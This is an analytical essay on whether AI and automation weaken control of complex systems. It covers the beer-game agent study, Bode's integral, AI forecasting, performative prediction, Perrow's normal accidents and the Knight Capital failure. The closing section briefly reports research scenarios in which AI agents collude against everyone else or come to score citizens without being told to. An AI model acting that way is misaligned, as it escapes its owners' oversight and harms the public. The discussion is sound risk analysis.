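Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, compared agents with more than 100 students who played under the same conditions. Agents running on GPT-4o mini, an older model, incurred roughly twice the students' costs. Without special preparation, newer models that reason in steps before answering beat the students, by 33% for GPT-5 mini and 77% for Qwen-3 4B, a small model. With shared information and spending limits, the best set-up cut costs by 80%. The students were not professional managers, though Long and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the two groups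 performed about equally well.

These are averages over 30 runs of the same 25-week game, and the runs differed widely. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, but its worst run cost 8,644. Judging by the percentages, the students averaged between 5,900 and 6,900. A firm that switched to these agents would therefore usually have saved money, but occasionally have done worse than a typical student team.

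To find the source of the swings, Long and colleagues held customer demand at exactly four units a week. Orders still varied from run to run, slightly at the retailer and much more further up the chain, and the variation grew over the weeks. Long and colleagues call this growth the "agent bullwhip". An LLM's answers are partly random, so two agents in the same position may order different amounts. A small difference changes stocks and backlogs, which change the next orders. Because demand was constant, the disturbance came from the automation itself, which then amplified it.

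Large swings persisted even when the researchers asked the model for 10 answers, and then 100, and used the most common one. If chance alone had caused the swings, this should have removed them. The researchers attribute them instead to the models' lack of a sound ordering policy. The models overreact to backlogs and neglect beer that is already on the way, and taking the most common answer doesn't correct a mistake that most of the answers share.

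A crude limit worked much better. The researchers capped each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand, which stopped it from panic buying. For Qwen-3 4B, average cost fell by 22% and the worst run cost 45% less. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the runs varied, fell from 26% of the average to 12%. The same paper elsewhere gives the average saving for this model as only 3%, so the reduction in extremes is the more reliable result. Setting the cap required a rough estimate of how much beer customers would buy in total, though not a week-by-week forecast. A cap set for normal demand would also block necessary orders if demand really did triple.

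### Bode's integral: the price of feedback

Critics of automation can accept all these successes and still argue that keeping a system steady day to day leads to larger failures elsewhere. A theorem that the American engineer Hendrik Bode proved in the 1940s supports one version of this argument.

Any disturbance can be broken down into regular waves, some slow and some fast. For a wave of frequency ω, engineers define the sensitivity |S(iω)| as the size of the disturbance that gets through with feedback, divided by its size without feedback. A value of 0.5 means that feedback halves the disturbance, and a value of 2 means that feedback doubles it. If L is the combined response of the controller and the system around the loop, then S = 1/(1 + L). Bode showed that, under certain conditions,

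∫₀^∞ ln|S(iω)| dω = 0.

The natural logarithm, ln, is negative at frequencies where feedback shrinks disturbances and positive where it enlarges them. The integral adds these values over all frequencies, and the total must be zero, so feedback that shrinks disturbances at some frequencies must enlarge them at others.

Suppose a controller halves disturbances over a band of frequencies 10 units wide. The natural logarithm of 0.5 is about −0.693, so the band contributes −6.93. The controller can offset this by amplifying disturbances by a factor of 1.19 over a band 40 units wide, because ln 1.19 is about 0.173 and 40 × 0.173 is about 6.93. If the amplification is limited to a band 10 units wide, the factor rises to 2, and at 5 units it rises to 4. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed makes another part rise.

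The result holds for linear systems, in which doubling a disturbance doubles its effect, whose behaviour does not change over time. The system must be stable both with and without the feedback, and L must fall at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies. Most physical devices meet the last condition because motors and sensors cannot respond to very fast changes. If L falls only as fast as 1/ω, the total can be negative, which means that some of the reduction is not offset by amplification at other frequencies.

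If the system is unstable without feedback, the total is positive, and the controller must amplify more than it suppresses. The total equals π times the rate at which the unstable motion grows, or π times the sum of the rates if there are several unstable motions. For a stick balanced upright on a palm, with its weight at the top, this rate is the square root of gravity divided by length. It is about 3.1 per second for a stick one metre long and 6.3 for one of 25 centimetres, so the total is twice as large for the shorter stick. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) uses the same task to illustrate a related theorem about errors in the controller's measurements. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, relate the total to how much faster the system responds with feedback than without it.

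Under the theorem, feedback that suppresses some disturbances must amplify others. The theorem concerns slow and fast disturbances, not common and rare ones, so it does not show that automation trades frequent small problems for rare disasters. If most of the real disturbances are slow, a controller that halves them and slightly amplifies the fast ones reduces the total variation. The danger is that more fast disturbances may start to arrive, and the controller would amplify them. The theorem also does not apply directly to a stock market or a supply chain, because these are not linear and their participants change their behaviour.

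### Robust to expected shocks, fragile to others

Carlson and Doyle argue in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that systems tuned for high performance by designers or natural selection become robust to the uncertainties they were built for, but "hypersensitive to design flaws and unanticipated perturbations". The sizes of failures in such systems tend to follow a power law, which means that very large failures are rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict.

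The standard illustration is a forest. In a simplified version, a forester has 100 trees in a row, 50 in the west and 50 in the east, and enough firebreaks to divide them into 12 blocks. A spark burns down the whole block it lands in. Nine sparks in ten land in the west, so the best plan is to cut the west into nine small blocks and the east into three large ones. With the forest tuned to the expected sparks in this way, the average fire destroys 6.7 trees, a fifth fewer than the 8.3 it would destroy if he had divided the row evenly. But if the weather changes and nine sparks in ten land in the east, the average fire destroys 15.6 trees, nearly twice as many as with the even layout, which would still lose 8.3.

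Newman, Girvan and Farmer answer in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* that this fragility depends on the designer's goal. When they changed the model so that the designer gave extra weight to large losses, disasters became far less likely. In the example, a forester who mainly feared a large fire would choose the even layout. He would lose slightly more trees in a normal year, but no fire could destroy more than about eight trees, half the worst case under the tuned plan. But his caution protects him only from dangers he has thought of. Neither layout would contain a fire if wind carried sparks across the firebreaks.

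The accident rate for jets has fallen, even though it includes accidents that nobody expected. It would not have fallen if automation had merely replaced familiar crashes with an equal number of strange ones, so in aviation any new fragility has caused far fewer accidents than automation and the other improvements have prevented. But aviation is a favourable case. The worst ordinary accident destroys one or two aircraft, not the whole fleet, and investigators study each crash so that designers can plan for its cause. Neither advantage would apply to a failure that stopped a whole country's payments or electricity. A good record over a few decades is also weak evidence about events that happen less than once in that time.

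### What loosens the trade-off

Engineers have several ways to limit the amplification that steadying a system causes at other frequencies. One, which follows from Bode's arithmetic, is to use faster sensors and stronger actuators (the motors, valves or brakes that carry out a correction). These let a controller work over a wider range of frequencies, so it can spread the amplification more thinly. Over 400 units instead of 40, the amplification in the example would fall from 19% to less than 2%.

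A controller can avoid part of this trade-off if it gets information earlier. Bode's integral limits a controller that responds only after a disturbance has affected what it measures. A heating system that also reads the outdoor temperature can start the boiler before the room cools, and cars that send one another their speeds by radio can react to braking several vehicles ahead. Gunter and colleagues cite experiments in which these connected cruise controls made a line of cars string stable, even with human drivers in it, though no car on sale at the time had the feature. Without radio links, designers can let the gap between cars widen with speed instead of holding it fixed, which takes more road space. In about six of the seven car models that Gunter and colleagues tested, disturbances grew more slowly at the longest following distance than at the shortest.

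Information also helped in the beer game, but only certain kinds did. Croson and Donohue found that when people play, sharing stock levels along the chain reduces the bullwhip effect without removing it, and *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tried to replicate this with LLMs. When Long and colleagues gave every agent the current week's customer demand, costs fell by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied improved the weakest model further, but the more advanced models did worse than with the current figure alone. Telling agents about stock and beer in transit often made the swings larger.

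Stronger action does not always help either. The spending cap steadied the supply chain by weakening the agents' responses, just as halving the valve's response steadied the shower. Stronger corrections need fresher information, so an AI agent acting on a two-week-old signal controls the supply chain worse if it can order ten times as much beer.

Training the agents for the task was the most effective remedy in the beer game. Long and colleagues trained one model on simulated games, using experience from all four positions, and then had four copies play with only their local information. The average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and the cost of the worst run fell from 2,847 to 1,353. When they trained a separate model for each position on that position's own costs, the chain did worse than with untrained agents. This result matters for real supply chains, where the retailer, wholesaler, distributor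 and factory usually belong to different owners, who would each train an agent to cut their own costs.

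## Whether AI makes society easier or harder to forecast

AI also affects how early people see a disturbance coming. The second premise of the argument that AI weakens control is that AI makes outcomes harder to predict. So far, forecasters' track records are mostly evidence that AI makes prediction easier, but the clearest gains are in weather forecasting, and the weather, unlike society, does not react to forecasts.

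### Weather and world events

Traditional weather models simulate the physics of the atmosphere, while an AI model learns from past weather how one atmospheric state tends to follow another. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its first AI model into daily use in February 2025, alongside its physics-based one. ECMWF (2025) reported that the new model beat leading physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and cut the energy used per forecast about a thousandfold.

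Because chaos limits any single forecast, meteorologists also run ensembles, which are sets of slightly different forecasts whose spread shows how uncertain the outlook is. ECMWF has run an AI ensemble of 51 forecasts since July 2025. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* explains that all of them include random variation, so each is a sample from the model's learned range of outcomes. The ensemble achieved gains of up to 20%, but it works on a 31-kilometre grid, compared with 9 kilometres for the physics-based ensemble, which ECMWF still calls indispensable for fine detail. Long-range forecasting remains difficult. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026), forecasts improved less for weeks three and four than for two weeks ahead, and seasonal forecasts had only modest skill.

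Elections, wars and company results are harder to forecast, and for years AI systems lagged behind superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the two by Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and a forecast of 70% for something that happens scores 0.09. The best AI model was still 0.017 behind when the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

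In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. AI systems do best on questions generated automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics. On questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms, which need more judgement about one-off events, only Cassi's system and one anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

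Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the matter, disputes the claim. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute is comparing improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. The institute accepts that this makes the comparison less reliable over time and plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) argues separately that ForecastBench's market questions do not show that AI forecasts better than the market. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price, and by August none of its 527 forecasters had reliably beaten that price, so a program that copied it would have done about as well as the best of them.

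In early 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 1.25 points per question over 99 questions, according to *FutureEval spring results* from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The lead was small enough to be due to chance, and had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. On a yes-or-no question where the professionals gave 70% to the outcome that occurred, a 20-point lead means the bots gave it about 57%, and a 1.25-point lead means they gave it about 69%. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

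In September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI firms, compares such wins to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests. Even so, AI can now forecast many public events about as well as very good human forecasters, and far faster, which counts against the simplest form of the second premise.

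Success in these tournaments is of limited use for control, because they mostly ask what will happen, while someone trying to control a system needs to know what will happen if she acts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions of this kind when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. For example, the economy may be more likely to do badly if the opposition wins, but only because a bad economy helps the opposition win. To separate causation from correlation, the institute's researchers are using a computer strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on.

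### Financial crises and individual lives

Danielsson warned that financial crises are rare, so there are few examples to learn from. *A SPOT in the dark*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Kellner, Lang and colleagues, looks for warnings in the news instead. The researchers had an LLM read roughly a million *Financial Times* articles from January 2005 to May 2026. The LLM filtered out articles that were not mainly about economics or finance, then picked out those describing something that could severely harm the euro area's economy or financial system within a year. It rated the probability and severity of each risk from 0 to 3.

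For each article, the researchers multiplied the two ratings. A report on the stock market fall that followed American tariffs in April 2025 scored 3 on both, giving 9, while an economic article that described no such threat counted as 0. Their indicator, SPOT (Severity and Probability Of Triggers), is the average score of all the economic and financial articles, smoothed over three months. It peaked around the start of the 2008 financial crisis, the euro area debt crisis, the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Adding SPOT to a model that estimates how low economic growth could fall in a one-in-ten bad case improved the model's fit by more than 6% for the next quarter and more than 10% for the next year. Established measures of financial stress improved it less.

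These percentages describe how well the model fits data from 2005 to 2024, not how well it forecasts a crisis it has not seen. A peak around the start of a crisis may also mean only that journalists were reporting trouble that had already begun. The LLM might also have recognised past crises from its training data, which ran to October 2023. Kellner and colleagues told it to use only the article it was given, and found that it agreed with a newer model on about 83% of articles from both before and after its training data ended. SPOT also rose during the Middle East war in spring 2026, which the LLM could not have learned about in training. The ECB recommends such tools as a complement to expert judgement and stress tests.

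Sceptics have stronger evidence about individual lives. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families when a child was 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine. They also had the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers scored them on families whose outcomes they had not seen. The best entries explained about a fifth of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about a twentieth in the other four outcomes. They did little better than a simple statistical model with four variables.

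Later work has been more mixed. In 2023 Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a model with the same basic design as an LLM on the work and health records of millions of Danes, and it predicted early deaths better than existing methods. In 2024 Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the American study to find out why the predictions had failed. One reason was that important events happened after the data ended or were missing from it. A better algorithm cannot recover those events, although better records might capture some of them. These studies show that AI has improved some forecasts much more than others, but they don't show that it has made lives less predictable.

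### When a forecast changes the outcome

The sceptics' better argument is that people react to forecasts. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it described and so invalidate itself, as *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts. Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart stated in 1975, is that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control. If regulators relied on SPOT, for example, banks would have a reason to play down their troubles when talking to journalists.

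The American economist Robert Lucas made a related point in 1976, now called the Lucas critique. A pattern observed under one policy may not hold under another, because people take the policy into account when they make decisions. Families might save most of a one-off tax rebate, but if the government paid it every year, they would come to expect it and spend more. A model trained only on the one-off rebate would underestimate how much families spend from a yearly one, however much data it had.

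Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought this problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge him more interest, which makes him more likely to default. The usual remedy for an inaccurate model is to retrain it on new data, but the new data reflect the model's influence. Whether repeated retraining settles on a stable model depends largely on how strong that influence is.

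Take a simple case in which a forecaster publishes a number, people react, and

outcome = 10 + e × forecast.

The forecaster then uses the latest outcome as the next forecast. Suppose the number is the percentage of a bank's customers who withdraw their savings in a given week. Ten per cent would withdraw anyway, and with e = 0.5, each percentage point in the forecast causes another 0.5 per cent of customers to withdraw. A first forecast of 10 leads to an outcome of 15, then 17.5, then 18.75, and the numbers settle at 20. The forecast is now exactly right, but half of the withdrawals happen because of it. With e = 1.2, the same first forecast leads to 22, then 36.4, 53.7, 74.4 and 99.3, when almost all the customers withdraw.

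When a higher forecast leads people to act in ways that lower the outcome, e is negative. Suppose an app forecasts the delay on a road in minutes, and drivers avoid the road when the forecast is high. With e = −1.2, a forecast of 5 minutes leads to a delay of 4. If the app then forecasts 4, drivers return and the delay rises to 5.2. If it keeps using the latest delay as its next forecast, the following delays are 3.76, 5.49 and 3.41, and the swings keep growing even though the data is always current.

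A forecast of 4.55 minutes would have come true, because 10 − 1.2 × 4.55 is about 4.55. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered Morgenstern by proving that such a forecast exists whenever the outcome lies within fixed limits and changes with the forecast without sudden jumps. Their proof doesn't guarantee that a forecaster who keeps updating will find it. In this example, each update multiplies the distance from the right forecast by e, so the forecasts settle on the right one only if e lies between −1 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem for machine learning models gives the same limit here if the model minimises its squared error.

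The swings in the road example come partly from how the forecaster updates. If she moves only halfway from her last forecast to the latest outcome, she goes from 5 to 4.5 and then to 4.55, and the delay settles. The shower valve with the delayed sensor also needed a gentler correction. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows more generally that suitably restrained retraining can settle even when a model very strongly influences its data, if the data also contain a stable signal. But *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when predictions have a strong influence, a single stable model may not exist or may be extremely hard to compute.

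A stable forecast may still be bad for the people it concerns. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits a model to people as they are, from steering, which moves people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Suppose a group of borrowers has a 70% risk of default when the bank forecasts 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true risk by 0.2 points. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the true risk is then also 75%. But a bank that cared only about minimising its expected squared error would forecast about 83%, which raises the true risk to about 77%. That forecast is too high, but its expected squared error is lower because default has become more certain. The borrowers are more predictable but worse off than under the stable forecast, which is the kind of loss Nowotny warned about.

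### What wide use of AI forecasts would do

In these examples, e depends on how many people act on a forecast and how strongly each person reacts. Suppose e would be −2 if every driver followed the traffic app. With 30% of drivers using it, e is −0.6 and the delays settle. With 60%, e is −1.2 and the swings in delays grow. An app could therefore perform very well in a trial with a few users but cause growing swings once most drivers had it.

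Widely used AI forecasts would move e further from zero if many people received the same forecast, trusted it, and let software act on it at once. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds are among the quickest buyers, and that the forecasting company Mantic has supplied a large American company and the British government. Mantic's co-founder thinks AI forecasts probably already affect markets slightly because customers trade on them. Private forecasts that nobody acts on have no such effect. Users who receive different forecasts may partly cancel one another out, and physical limits restrict some reactions, as when drivers have no other road to take.

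A forecaster who knew e could allow for people's reactions and publish 4.55 minutes from the start. AI might help her estimate e, but that is a question about cause and effect, which AI forecasters have not yet been shown to answer reliably. Her estimate would also go out of date as more people adopted the app. Performative effects therefore give the second premise some support, but only for outcomes that depend on human reactions, and only where those reactions are strong or hard to estimate.

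### Forecasting AI itself

AI may also make the future harder to predict by changing the world in ways nobody can foresee, such as by producing new inventions or automating much human work. People who study AI disagree widely about how soon this might happen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The survey used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform top professionals in almost all non-physical work. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project, a research group, expects much faster progress. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by an international panel of experts with the backing of many governments, describes three plausible paths for progress by 2030: it could slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically.

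According to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress year after year, and in summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the seven Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. Some experts regard these errors as one large miss that affected many related questions. Others think the usual method of starting from historical rates works badly for AI. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench human benchmark by 2028. Five months later, the institute announced likely parity.

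All this is good evidence that nobody can confidently forecast AI progress, and a government planning for 2035 should take it seriously. But it does not prove that the world has become less predictable. People can disagree about something knowable, such as the number of sweets in a jar, and they can agree that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads even though nobody can predict the toss. Forecasters also disagree about AI partly because they define terms and weigh the same evidence differently. Above all, the spread of opinion in a single year does not show a change over time. That would require evidence that forecasts on comparable questions were better in the past.

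A proper measurement would use the same kinds of questions every year, such as next quarter's unemployment or next month's food prices, always looking equally far ahead. It would compare two sets of forecasts with a naive guess, such as no change. One set would come from a fixed statistical method, refitted each year to the same amount of recent data. If the method's advantage over the naive guess shrank, the patterns it relied on would have become less useful. The other set would come from the best forecasters available, human or AI, and would show how much people could foresee. If the fixed method got worse while the best forecasters got better, the world would have become more complicated, but people would still be able to forecast further ahead.

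To find out whether AI was responsible, researchers would then have to compare areas that adopted it early with similar ones that adopted it late, since wars and pandemics also make forecasts less accurate. They would also need to report large, rare events separately, because thousands of accurate forecasts of food prices could hide one missed financial crisis. ForecastBench could provide part of such a record because it already generates new questions each year from fixed templates, but its human baseline goes back only to 2024.

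## Coupling: accidents from parts that interact

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some technologies give their operators neither the understanding nor the time to correct a failure. He developed the argument after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, and concluded that such plants would eventually have serious accidents, however well people ran them. If he was right, and if AI makes more systems this hard to understand and correct in time, Carr's argument regains much of the support it lost when control turned out not to depend on long-range forecasts.

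### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), traces these accidents to two properties. One is interactive complexity: parts can affect one another outside the normal sequence of production, whether or not the designers intended it. On an assembly line, a broken machine holds up the next one, and anyone can see where the trouble began. In a chemical plant, a leaking pipe might short-circuit a temperature sensor beneath it, so that the operators see a false temperature instead of a leak.

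The other property is tight coupling. Coupling is how strongly and quickly a change in one part affects the others. The essay *when accidents are normal* quotes Perrow, who says coupling is tight when there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items". A university is complex but loosely coupled. If the chemistry building floods, the historians keep teaching, and the university has weeks to find the chemists another room.

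Designers cannot test every interaction in a complex system. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that could fail together and 161,700 groups of three. Most of these combinations are probably harmless, but nobody knows in advance which are harmful.

People can usually manage either property alone. *Normal Accidents*, an encyclopedia article on the theory, explains that two failures can interact unexpectedly without causing a normal accident if people have time to solve the problem before it becomes critical. In a tightly coupled system with simple interactions, failures spread quickly but in known ways, so engineers can prepare an automatic response. When a system has both properties, the operators don't understand the failure, and it spreads while they are working it out. Acting on their first guess about the cause may make it worse. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they follow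 from the system's design, even though they may be very rare.

Safety devices added to prevent accidents can also help cause them, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. According to the publisher's summary of Perrow's book, tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown at Chernobyl.

Backup parts can also protect less than they seem to. Suppose a rocket has two seals, each of which fails on one flight in 100. If the failures are independent, both seals fail together on one flight in 10,000. But if cold weather also disables both at once on one flight in 1,000, the risk is about eleven times as high, and a third identical seal would hardly reduce it. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) recounts how the failure of one seal in the space shuttle Challenger led to the failure of its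 backup. Confidence in the backup had helped persuade the people in charge to launch in the cold.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, three researchers at Berkeley, replied to Perrow in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) by looking for organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents. They accept that the idea of normal accidents seems well grounded in theory and experience, but they found three exceptions: air traffic control, the US Navy's aircraft carriers and the managers of a Californian electricity grid. The carriers are the most surprising, because their crews are young and largely inexperienced and half of their officers leave each year.

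Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports Navy figures of 776 naval aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. Aircraft also improved greatly in that time, and the totals are not adjusted for how much the Navy flew, so we cannot tell from them how much of the decline came from good organisation.

Researchers later listed the habits such organisations share. Their staff treat small failures as warnings, distrust simple explanations and stay committed to recovering from mistakes. In a crisis they defer to whoever knows most about the problem, and workers on the spot may break a foolish rule to keep the system safe. These habits require people who know the technology in detail, and an organisation that hands its routine work to AI may find it harder to train them.

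Leveson and colleagues argue that neither Perrow nor his critics have found a fair test. A plane crash seems to support Perrow, while the long decline in crashes seems to support his critics. Near-accidents with nuclear weapons can count for either side, depending on whether the reader credits luck or good safeguards. One difficulty is that Perrow calls accidents inevitable without saying how often they should happen, so no accident-free period, however long, could refute him.

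Perrow's classification of industries can be tested, because it implies that the complex and tightly coupled ones should have more accidents than the rest. Leveson and colleagues find that they do not. Perrow puts nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, but no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident, and airliners rarely crash. He puts manufacturing at the opposite end, although many oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred some industries' properties from how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

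The case against Perrow has a similar weakness. His critics cite air traffic control as a safe system that is tightly coupled, but Leveson and colleagues reply that it is safe because its designers coupled it loosely. They divided the airspace into sectors, limited the handovers between sectors, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can likewise delay or divert an incoming plane.

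Leveson and colleagues conclude that risk depends on the design of each system, and that engineers usually have a say in how tightly to couple it. This fits the record better than either theory. It also means that whether AI makes control harder has to be judged system by system, not for a whole industry at once. But slack costs money, and loosely coupled designs are often less efficient. A firm that uses AI to work faster and keep less in reserve is choosing tighter coupling, even if nobody there thinks of it that way.

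### How many connections a system can bear

Perrow never gave his two properties numbers. Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, had already done something close to that in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (1972). Many ecologists then believed that complex ecosystems were more stable than simple ones. May tested the idea on a mathematical system with n parts, each of which returns to its normal state if left alone. He then let the parts affect one another at random:

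dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ bᵢⱼxⱼ.

Here xᵢ is how far part i is from its normal state. The term −xᵢ pulls it back, and bᵢⱼ is the effect of part j on part i. C is the share of possible connections that exist, so with C = 0.1 each part responds to about a tenth of the others. The effects are as likely to be positive as negative, and s is their typical size (their standard deviation) compared with the strength of the pull back to normal. May found that a large system of this kind is almost certainly stable if

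s√(nC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the value is above 1.

The square root appears because random effects partly cancel. Each part receives about nC influences, some pushing it up and some down, so their combined effect grows with √(nC) instead of nC. When that effect is stronger than the pull back to normal, a small disturbance grows.

With 100 parts and s = 0.3, the value is 0.95 when 10% of pairs interact, and the system is stable. When 20% interact, the value is 1.34 and the system is unstable, although no part has become less reliable. The limit in this example is about 11 connections per part. The system could grow to 1,000 parts and stay stable if each part still had only ten connections. If every part recovered twice as fast, s would halve to 0.15 and the limit would rise to about 44 connections. May's criterion therefore supports Perrow on one point, that connections alone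 can make a system of sound parts unstable. It also supports the view of Leveson and colleagues that designers can compensate.

However, real networks are not random, and some structures are stable at any level of connectivity. If influence runs only one way, as in a strict chain of command, no disturbance can return to the part where it started. Even if all 4,950 pairs among 100 parts interacted, however strongly, each part would settle once the parts above it had settled. The disturbance may still grow on its way down, as it did in the line of cars with cruise control. Pairs of parts that affect each other in opposite ways also make a network more stable. More hares feed more foxes, which then eat more hares, so each species checks the other's growth.

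Other structures are less stable than random ones. If every influence is positive, as when traders copy one another's purchases, the influences can't cancel out. Replacing s = 0.3 with a fixed positive effect of 0.3 lowers the limit from about 11 connections per part to about three. A warning based on May's criterion therefore requires knowing who influences whom and in which direction, not just how many connections there are. The criterion also applies only to small disturbances near one normal state. A market that fails the test might move to another price and stay there.

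### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The Knight Capital failure is a good test of these ideas because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published a detailed account of it in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC describes a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

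Knight made the first mistake in 2003, nine years before the accident, when it stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. While Power Peg was in use, a counter stopped it from sending more small orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. Power Peg would no longer stop when the customer's order was filled, but this did no harm as long as nothing activated it.

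In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a trading scheme the New York Stock Exchange was about to open. The code reused an order marker that had once switched on Power Peg, which Knight meant to delete at the same time. Staff installed the new code over several days, starting on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed.

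From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent a group of Knight employees 97 e-mails that named the program and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending small orders. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on.

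Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, gave no automatic warnings and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account held trades from several sources, nobody could quickly tell where the growing position came from.

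Knight's engineers then tried to repair the program while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The marked orders now activated Power Peg on those servers too, which made the problem worse. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system from the market.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, or roughly 19,000 per order. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million. Other investors got better or worse prices than they should have, because the price of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them. Knight also agreed to pay $12 million to settle the first case brought under the SEC's market access rule (SEC, 2013).

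This looks very much like a normal accident. Each fault was ordinary, the combination surprised everyone, and the operators made it worse because they had misunderstood it. But according to the SEC's order, a simple second check of the installation could have prevented it. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk went on using test data after a weekend drill. It fixed that fault but didn't look for others that could send wrong orders, which an organisation with the habits that the Berkeley researchers and their successors describe would have done.

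The accident did not involve AI. The program followed fixed rules and learned nothing, and the SEC's order does not mention AI. Knight's new code worked wherever it had been installed, and removing it did further damage, so Carr was wrong to blame a bug in the new program in his essay for Edge. The case is strong evidence that fast automation can turn a small mistake into a very large loss, but it is little help in judging whether AI makes such mistakes more likely. AI might have made the program's behaviour harder to trace, but it might also have caught the problem by reading the 97 e-mails.

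Knight's failure began inside one firm, whereas in the Flash Crash of 2010 many firms' programs reacted to one another. Knight owned every server involved and could have disconnected them all.

### AI agents that interact

Recent work on AI agents is mostly about cases where no single owner can do that. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways a group of agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may fight, and agents that should compete may collude against everyone else. In the last case, every agent may work as its owner intended, so testing each agent alone would reveal no fault.

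Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, call Hammond and colleagues' work the closest to their own, but concentrate on harm to large parts of society. They developed two scenarios. In the first, trading agents in an electricity grid follow one another and make prices volatile, or keep prices high without any explicit agreement. In the second, agents that deal with social welfare gradually come to score citizens without being told to. Both scenarios are carefully described but hypothetical, and they do not indicate how likely such failures are.

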